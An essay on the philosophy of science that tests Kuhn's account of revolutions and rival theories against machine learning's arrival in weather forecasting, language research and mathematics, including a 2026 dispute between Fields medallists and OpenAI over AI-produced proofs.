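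In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues reviewed whether deep learning could beat physical models at forecasting the weather, and concluded that this would take several fundamental breakthroughs. Deep learning models did it within two years. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, a physicist working alone, published a network that roughly matched leading physical models at coarse resolution, and Nvidia published another the same month. Huawei's Pangu-Weather beat ECMWF's main forecast on standard scores that November. DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December and beat the same forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, each a combination of a variable, an altitude and a number of days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine.

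The most common of these scores is the root mean square error. If *fᵢ* is the forecast for place *i*, *oᵢ* is what actually happened there, and there are *N* places, then, leaving out an adjustment for area,

RMSE = √[Σ(*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)² / *N*].

A well-known weakness of this score is that forecasters can improve it by hedging. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, and each is equally likely. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 mm in both towns the other half, which gives an error of about 14 mm over many such storms. A forecaster who always predicts 10 mm for both towns has an error of only 10 mm, even though that outcome is impossible. Networks trained to minimise this error learn to hedge in the same way. Their forecasts several days ahead looked too smooth and underestimated the strongest winds in tropical cyclones.

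Specialists spotted these faults quickly, but did not reject the whole approach over them. By 2023 ECMWF was publishing forecasts from the companies' models on its website, and that October it launched the first version of its own model, AIFS. In February 2025 it began running AIFS as a regular service alongside its physical model, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. Researchers also dealt with the smoothing problem by training networks to produce a range of possible outcomes, as DeepMind did with GenCast in 2024.

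No crisis preceded the change in weather forecasting, since physical models were producing better forecasts than ever. Little conversion was needed either, because forecasters didn't have to choose between physical models and neural networks. They can compare both forecasts every morning and learn within days which was closer. The physical model still does better in some conditions. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that it beat the leading networks at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which by definition exceed anything in the training data for that place. The networks also depend on physical models for the archive they are trained on and for the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts.

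The companies were outsiders, but forecasters had made it easy for them to enter the field. In 2020 Stephan Rasp, Peter Dueben of ECMWF and others published WeatherBench, a set of data and scores designed for machine learning researchers. DeepMind had received the same kind of help with proteins through CASP.

### Language research

Researchers who wanted computers to process language went through several changes of method before ChatGPT. Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for a 2023 study, and they described a recurring cycle in which a new method brings a rush of easy gains, followed by slower exploratory work. They had seen this with statistical methods, neural networks, and models trained on huge quantities of text before being adapted to a task. They thought other changes were unprecedented, including the field's dependence on a few shared software tools. A senior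 researcher might therefore have lived through three "paradigm shifts". Kuhn's account could accommodate that many, because he allowed for small revolutions within communities of perhaps 25 people.

The study also found that the number of first-time authors in the field's main archive had been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s, so newcomers would be common among the field's innovators by chance alone.

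The latest of these changes began with the transformer, a type of neural network Google researchers introduced in 2017. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 researchers about what followed. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled a workshop where one of the transformer's inventors stressed, almost as a provocation, that its design owed nothing to insights about language. The academics' main reaction was that it was "all just hacks". Ray Mooney, a professor at the University of Texas, was unimpressed, while his student Nazneen Rajani saw a turning point. Kuhn would predict this contrast between young and old, but Thomas McCoy, also early in his career, remembered his research team dismissing transformers as "a flash in the pan".

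OpenAI's GPT-3 changed many minds in 2020, because it could perform a new task after reading a few lines of instructions. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations, and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is one of the clearest converts in any of these fields. He set out to show his group that GPT-3 had merely memorised its answers, and chose to test it with logic questions. They didn't show that it had, and he admitted to the group that it was more than a party trick.

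Other researchers thought no such test could settle the matter. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two islands and learns to imitate them perfectly. The octopus would still not know what the words refer to, because it has never been on land. When Julian Michael, Sam Bowman and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, respondents split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. Only 17 per cent agreed that scale could solve practically any important problem, although respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would.

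By then Michael considered language research "a field in crisis", and it had several of Kuhn's symptoms, with researchers arguing about fundamentals and doctoral students feeling they had to take a side. But these arguments grew bitter after the new method arrived, just as specialists in protein structure had become alarmed after AlphaFold succeeded. Language researchers were distressed because someone else's program was solving their puzzles, which is almost the opposite of a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At a conference the following week, people asked whether that conference would be the last.

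Two things made this change harder to accept than AlexNet. OpenAI kept GPT-3's workings private and charged for access, so academics complained that studying it amounted to free product testing. And according to Bowman, the people in industry who were building ever larger models had never worked closely with academic language researchers, and the academics saw them as outsiders. But some of them had long experience in the field, such as Jacob Devlin, who led the work on Google's influential BERT model and had published on machine translation for years.

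Quanta Magazine asked its interviewees whether large language models were a paradigm shift. Anna Rogers said no, because researchers had been transferring knowledge from large bodies of text to other tasks since 2013. Potts leaned towards yes, because researchers no longer ask questions that used to seem central. He used to work on whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, which hardly anyone now treats as a central problem. This is good evidence for Kuhn's claim that a revolution changes which problems count. It is weaker evidence for a Kuhn loss, since language models can classify emotions and the field has just lost interest in the problem. McCoy said researchers have also gained the ability to test some old philosophical questions about language by experiment.

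Bender is the closest to a holdout, and told the magazine that the move to chatbots was a dead end. Language models have become far more capable since then. That weakens predictions that they would soon reach a limit, but not her argument about meaning, which wasn't about how well a model performs.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 21 September, in a statement titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

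The largest release came on 6 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one undermined two others that depended on it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly three hours of computation by ChatGPT's Pro version. The company also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By December, AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, as Braverman notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026).

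Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Terence Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It makes roughly this argument:

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
2. Famous problems used to work well as landmarks. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them.
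3. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks, and announce solutions too quickly to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work properly.
4. Mass-producing answers in this way could destroy the ground from which new ideas and new mathematicians grow.

None of the signatories argued that the proofs were wrong, and they accept at the start of the declaration that language models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. He became more critical as the models improved, which is the reverse of what Kuhn's converts did.

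The complaint about citation arose from work on Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been making progress on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, recounts that Buckmaster suspected OpenAI's system had learned from work the two had entered into OpenAI's coding tool. He had no direct evidence, and OpenAI said his prompts could not have influenced the system. Buckmaster gave the main credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had devised the strategy some years before. According to the report, OpenAI's announcement did not mention them.

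### The replies to the declaration

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains the sharpest objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians keep changing what they count as understanding, or even as a proof. For example, they accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects them to build on machine-made proofs in the same way.

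M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied that universities had rewarded mathematicians for output long before AI arrived. He thought it strange to spend decades building such institutions and then blame machines for being good at producing papers. This helps to explain why the companies chose famous problems, since mathematicians had told everyone that these problems mattered. But it doesn't show that the signatories are inconsistent. Rewarding proofs was sensible while only people could prove hard theorems, because a proof was strong evidence that somebody had understood something new, but it may not be sensible now.

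Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, explained why he refused to sign in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). He sees a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He includes himself in the first group and did not want to tell its members that their temperament was wrong. He had described this division in an essay a quarter of a century earlier. Gowers also had a personal reason to regret the change. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and he wrote that they had to accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" when language models succeeded without insight of that kind.

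Others wrote about what mathematicians should do next. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that human understanding can deepen even as mathematical results depend on it less, if institutions change. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that hiring rely less on publication lists and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, which test whether a person understands the subject. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its papers "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), and the company promised to pay for workshops on understanding AI's major results.

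### Is this the disagreement Kuhn described?

The dispute resembles the complaint that Newton had not explained attraction. Many mathematicians have a similar complaint about correct proofs that teach them nothing. They had a smaller version of the argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston, another Fields Medallist, later wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

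But both sides here accept the same standard of proof, and a computer can apply it. They also broadly agree in public that understanding matters. The deepest disagreement, over whether problems or understanding come first, divides mathematicians themselves and is much older than language models. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a similar division between two models of progress. In one, progress means working through a list of major problems, while in the other, mathematics is open-ended and tied to human purposes. Mathematicians were comfortable holding both views while the same work served both.

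The word "crisis" can also mislead, because the crisis in mathematics is about careers and purpose. Gowers agrees with the signatories that there is one, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief, anger and a talk at Berkeley where students and professors kept interrupting the speaker, who had warned that their profession might not survive. A crisis in Kuhn's sense requires a field to lose confidence in its own methods, and mathematicians had not lost confidence in theirs before AI began to solve their problems.

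A change of Kuhn's kind could still follow. If Nguyen is right, later mathematicians may be content to build on proofs that nobody has fully understood, and may stop demanding human insight as physicists stopped demanding a mechanism for gravity. They would then lose the understanding that the old standard required. Braverman urges mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of asking what will, and Scott Aaronson, who published Braverman's essay, sees the choice of which mathematics is interesting as their last stronghold. Kuhn left that choice to the scientific community, but companies may now solve problems faster than the community can decide whether the problems are worth solving.

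### Why some fields accepted the change quickly

An agreed score only partly explains quick acceptance. LeCun's reviewers rejected a paper that, by his account, had the best results on three accepted datasets. The disputes have been most bitter in language research and mathematics, even though language researchers had plenty of benchmarks and mathematicians have perhaps the strictest test, since a proof checked in Lean is either valid or not.

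The score also has to measure what the specialists want. A forecaster wants to know tomorrow's weather, so a forecast with a smaller error is better even if nobody can explain how the network made it. When the usual score rewarded forecasts that were too smooth, forecasters could describe what was missing and measure that too. In vision, most researchers wanted programs that recognised objects, and those who had hoped to learn how vision works conceded once the gap in accuracy was large enough. Linguists and mathematicians also want to understand their subjects, and neither benchmarks nor valid proofs measure how much a person understands.

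Specialists also find it easier to accept a method they can run, inspect and combine with their own. AlexNet's designers released their code, and ECMWF had its own model within a year of Huawei's. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's code, and the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts was still unavailable to mathematicians when the company published them. Weather forecasters also remained essential, because the networks needed their observations and physical models.

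People who fear for their careers are probably less willing to welcome a change, but the fear doesn't reliably stop them from accepting it. Protein specialists were afraid of becoming obsolete and still agreed within days that AlphaFold 2 had won. Mathematicians have so far responded to the proofs in much the same way, though they dispute who gets the credit, who does the unpaid work of checking, and what the proofs are for.

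The comparison is also uneven because vision researchers have had fourteen years to forget their quarrels, while the mathematicians' declaration was less than three months old in early December 2026. The mathematicians' dispute may fade as the new proofs reach textbooks. It would be easier to settle if they agreed on how to test whether an AI proof has increased human understanding, for instance by checking whether students who study it can then solve a related problem without help.

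## Do other theories of scientific change fit these cases better?

Machine learning transformed protein structure prediction, Go and weather forecasting without the crisis that Kuhn expected, and most specialists accepted it quickly. Several of Kuhn's critics proposed theories of scientific change that don't require a crisis, and Kuhn later revised his own account.

### Instruments, experiments and theories

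The logical positivists, philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories are replaced. Kuhn and others replied that observation depends on theory, so a revolution in theory disrupts observation at the same time. The historian of physics Peter Galison thinks both sides were wrong to tell the history of science as a single story. His essay *Trading Zone*, which draws on his book *Image and Logic* (1997), divides twentieth-century physicists into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each group had its own journals and conferences, and the groups changed their methods at different times. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison compares these staggered changes to a brick wall, which is stronger because its joints don't line up.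 Because the changes are staggered, physicists can test a radically new theory with instruments they already trust.

Galison uses the mass of the electron to question Kuhn's idea of incommensurability. Kuhn said that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's are different concepts, which physicists can measure in the same way only at low speeds. But in the early 1900s, Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer measured the mass of very fast electrons to choose between theories. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Einstein did not start from that idea, yet all three accepted that the measurements were relevant. Lorentz wrote that Kaufmann's results would force him to abandon his hypothesis, while Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly.

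Galison calls the setting where such groups cooperate a "trading zone". Like two peoples who trade, they have to agree on the terms of exchange but not on what the goods mean. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) gives the example of the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. The physicists' electromagnetic theory was too complicated to apply to real equipment, and the engineers' radio methods failed at microwave frequencies. The two groups slowly built a simplified language that both could use, and it grew into the field of microwave physics.

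CASP was a trading zone of this kind, and its scores gave biologists and DeepMind's engineers a common measure of success. The engineers could treat a protein as a shape to match, and the biologists could treat it as a molecule with a function, without having to agree on one view. Prediction methods changed abruptly, but the experiments and the main score stayed the same, so everyone could judge the result. This explains the specialists' quick agreement better than Kuhn's account does.

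### New tools and new concepts

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who drew on Galison's work, thought new tools cause most scientific revolutions. In a talk excerpted by Rickard in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, Dyson says that concept-driven revolutions explain old things in new ways, while in tool-driven ones scientists discover new things that they then have to explain. He counts seven major concept-driven revolutions in the past 500 years, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and quantum mechanics. He estimates that there were about twenty tool-driven ones, such as the one that followed Galileo's use of the telescope, but he doesn't list them, so the estimate is hard to check. He also unfairly claims that Kuhn based his idea on the single example of quantum mechanics, when Kuhn's book covers Copernicus, Lavoisier and Dalton in much more depth.

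Dyson's distinction is most useful for explaining timing. Kuhn would expect a new approach to succeed when specialists lose confidence in the old one, while Dyson would expect this when a new tool becomes available. Neural networks fit Dyson better because, according to Bao and Li, they became practical only with graphics processors. Coevolution likewise became useful to biologists only after DNA sequencing became cheap. Go also fits Dyson's description, since programs showed professionals strong moves that they are still trying to explain.

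But new tools are rarely enough. AlexNet's designers used two graphics cards that any vision researcher could have bought, but most of the field did not think neural networks were worth the trouble. Dyson accepted that science needs both tools and concepts. In a passage quoted in the blog post *kuhn and galison* (2019), he wrote that Kuhn and Galison differ largely in emphasis.

### Rival research programmes

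The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Kuhn had made scientific revolutions look irrational, and he wanted a test of when scientists are right to switch theories. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) describes science as a contest between research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, a protective belt of other assumptions that they can change, and a set of methods for solving problems. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, Newtonians keep the laws of motion and gravitation and look for an unknown planet that might be pulling on it.

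A programme is progressive if it keeps predicting new facts, as Newton's did when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its members only adjust it to fit facts they already know. Scientists tend to leave degenerating programmes for progressive ones, and Lakatos considered this a rational kind of revolution.

Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, also argues that Kuhn's normal science is just a programme that has achieved a monopoly, and that such monopolies are rare and brief. If rivals normally coexist, a new programme doesn't have to wait for a crisis. Louis de Broglie published his first version of wave mechanics in 1924, when Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was in trouble, but Lakatos called the timing a coincidence. He also wanted scientists to protect young programmes from powerful rivals, because early results can be misleading.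 The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905.

Lakatos's theory fits computer vision well. It treats neural networks and hand-designed features as rival programmes that coexisted until neural networks pulled ahead, so it can explain why LeCun and Hinton, veterans of a neglected school, led the change. Kuhn's theory can't easily explain this.

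Lakatos's test needs some adjustment to fit these cases, though. He was thinking of theories from which scientists deduce surprising facts, while AlexNet was a program that labelled photographs better than earlier programs did, not a theory about them. He also wrote that scientists see an experiment as crucial only decades later, but AlexNet convinced most vision researchers within about two years, and AlphaFold 2 convinced protein specialists within days.

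Lakatos could reply that AlphaFold 2 and its main competitors in 2020 belonged to the same programme, since they all combined coevolution with deep learning. He thought scientists could choose between successive versions of one programme fairly routinely. But a historian could instead treat AlphaFold 2 as a rival programme with end-to-end learning in its hard core. Lakatos's prediction about how quickly specialists should agree therefore depends on how the historian classifies AlphaFold 2 after the fact.

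### Theories, methods and aims

In Kuhn's account, a paradigm's theories, methods and aims come largely as a package, so scientists on opposite sides of a revolution have little common ground for argument. The American philosopher Larry Laudan attacked this view in "Dissecting the Holist Picture", a chapter of *Science and Values* (1984). He argued that scientists can change any one of the three while keeping the others, and can use what they keep to judge the change. For example, when doctors learned that patients often feel better after taking pills with no active ingredient, they changed their methods and began testing drugs against dummy pills, but their aim was still to find out which drugs work.

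Laudan thought that revolutions look total because historians skip the intermediate steps. Suppose a field adopts a new theory in 1900, new methods in 1910 and new aims in 1920. A historian who compares 1890 with 1930 finds that everything has changed, although the field's members had some common ground at every step. In a student essay, Martinez objects that even if past changes were piecemeal, a sudden and total one remains possible. Martinez is right, but Laudan's account requires only that such changes be rare.

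Mathematics in 2026 fits Laudan's theory well. AI companies changed how people obtain proofs, but not what makes a proof valid. Mathematicians have used this shared standard to agree that the proofs are correct, even while arguing about the aims of their subject, as Laudan would expect. Kuhn would expect a dispute about aims to spread to the standards as well.

Scientists may also change their methods first and their aims later, much as Laudan described. Winsberg argues that AI is changing what scientists value. Newton explained the motion of planets, cannonballs and tides with only three laws of motion and one of gravitation, and scientists came to prize that kind of simplicity. Biologists now rely on predictions from a network with millions of adjustable numbers, and they may come to care less about simple theories as a result.

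Laudan also measured progress differently from Lakatos, focusing on solved problems rather than novel predictions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*. Laudan's measure suits AlexNet better, because AlexNet solved a recognised problem without predicting any new fact about the world.

### Transformations without a crisis

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out that DNA is a double helix. Each of its two strands determines the other, which immediately suggested that cells copy their genes by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. The discovery transformed biology, but it did not come out of a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* uses it as an objection to Kuhn's claim that discoveries and revolutions come about only after anomalies appear.

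Kuhn could reply that Watson and Crick solved a puzzle within normal science. They used X-ray images and established chemistry, and nobody had to give up a paradigm. This reply is consistent, but it means that Kuhn's theory of revolutions doesn't explain one of the most important changes in modern biology. It also requires a clear line between a field's paradigm and its other beliefs, and according to the encyclopedia, Kuhn probably never drew that line in detail.

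A better reply is that molecular biology was a young field acquiring its first paradigm. Kuhn did not require a crisis before a first paradigm, because there is no earlier one to lose confidence in. The double helix then became a model solution, from which biologists learned to explain what a molecule does by working out its structure.

This second reply doesn't help with AlphaFold 2, because structure prediction already had a paradigm. Kuhn would have to say that DeepMind solved the field's main puzzle by the field's own standards, which is roughly what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* notes that research in a field may stop because its members declare the central problems solved, but that such a break is not automatically a revolution.

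Some of Kuhn's successors dropped his sharp distinction between normal science and revolution. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the sociologist Barry Barnes and others came to see normal science as constantly revising its own paradigm. Kuhn had come close to this view in a 1961 paper on discovery. After astronomers discovered Uranus, for instance, they were more ready to explain similar anomalies by proposing another planet. Protein specialists' moves from contacts to distances, and then to end-to-end learning, look like two such revisions, the second much larger than the first.

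### New specialties

Kuhn later compared the growth of science to the branching of species. He developed the idea in lectures in 1987 and in *The Plurality of Worlds*, an unfinished book published posthumously in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that each specialty has a lexicon, a set of terms that sort its subject into kinds. Two kinds in a lexicon can share members only if one includes the other, as mammals include dogs. Researchers who need kinds that only partly overlap the old ones therefore can't just add them to the lexicon. They may form a separate specialty instead, and the difference in vocabulary then helps keep the two groups apart.

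K. Brad Wray, who had studied the ages of Kuhn's revolutionaries, developed this account in *Kuhn's Evolutionary Social Epistemology* (2011). One of his examples is virology. Researchers first thought viruses were very small bacteria. When they decided that viruses were a different kind of thing, they needed new concepts, and a new specialty formed. Bacteriologists could carry on as before. In 1962 Kuhn expected one side in a revolution to win, but on this later view both sides can survive and communicate less with each other.

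The physicists and sociologists who studied networks fit this description well, since they rarely cited each other and used different central concepts. Deep learning fits it badly. Bao and Li report that its own conference, which could have started a separate specialty, instead became one of machine learning's three most influential conferences within a few years, and deep learning came to dominate the whole field. Vision, language and protein researchers also share more methods than before. Kuhn could answer that sharing a method doesn't mean sharing a lexicon, because a biologist and a meteorologist who both use neural networks still classify entirely different things.

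### Is deep learning a revolution in its own right?

*The Denario project* (2025), a paper about AI agents that carry out research, claims that large language models bring exactly the kind of rupture Kuhn wrote about, because they change what it means to do science. But it does not identify a crisis or two communities with conflicting standards, and several of its claims are about what may happen. The revolutions Kuhn described took place within particular communities, whereas scientists in almost every field now use language models.

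By contrast, *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) leaves open whether AI can do more than speed up normal science. It proposes a test in which an AI system receives all the scientific data available up to 1905 and has to discover special relativity. It also warns that systems designed to work within existing frameworks could produce many small results while paradigm shifts become rarer. But Kuhn thought that precise normal science exposes anomalies. On that view, faster puzzle-solving could bring crises sooner, if someone looks closely at the results that don't fit.

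Andrews denies that machine learning is a fundamentally different way of knowing, because nobody can learn from data without some theoretical assumptions. The geometry built into AlphaFold 2 supports this. Fuller, in *The next scientific revolution won’t come from scientists*, hopes that generative AI will start a "metascientific revolution" by giving non-experts access to neglected research. This would change who uses scientific knowledge, but it could happen without any field changing its paradigm.

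### Which theory explains most?

Laudan's account explains the most with the fewest adjustments. It can explain why weather forecasters, who kept their physics and their aims, adapted easily, and why mathematicians accept proofs even when they strongly dislike how those proofs were produced. It doesn't explain why these changes happened when they did. Dyson's emphasis on tools is more useful for explaining the timing.

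A theory can also fit many cases because it rules out very little. The table shows what kind of evidence would count against each theory.

| Theory | What would count against it | Do these cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn in 1962 | Fields often change paradigm without a crisis | Yes, if these were changes of paradigm |
| Galison | Theories, experiments and instruments usually change together | No |
| Dyson | Major advances seldom follow new tools | No |
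| Lakatos | Scientists often leave progressive programmes for degenerating ones | No |
| Laudan | Theories, methods and aims often change all at once | No |
| Later Kuhn and Wray | Upheavals often unite specialties instead of dividing them | Partly |

Galison's account is hard to refute with any single case, because he says historians have to find out each time whether the changes coincide. Barnes's view is even harder to refute, since almost any history contains constant small revisions. Lakatos is vaguest about when a scientist should give up. By his standards, a researcher in 2005 could reasonably have stayed with neural networks or abandoned them. Kuhn's claim that a crisis comes first is easier to test, which is partly why the cases count against him so clearly.

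Laudan allows theories, methods and aims to change in any order, so his account also rules out fairly little. It would be easier to test with the added prediction that disputes should last longest where specialists disagree about aims. Language research and mathematics fit that prediction, but it came from those cases, so they can't test it. A fairer test would be to record what specialists in another field say they want from their research before machine learning arrives, and then see how long they argue about it.
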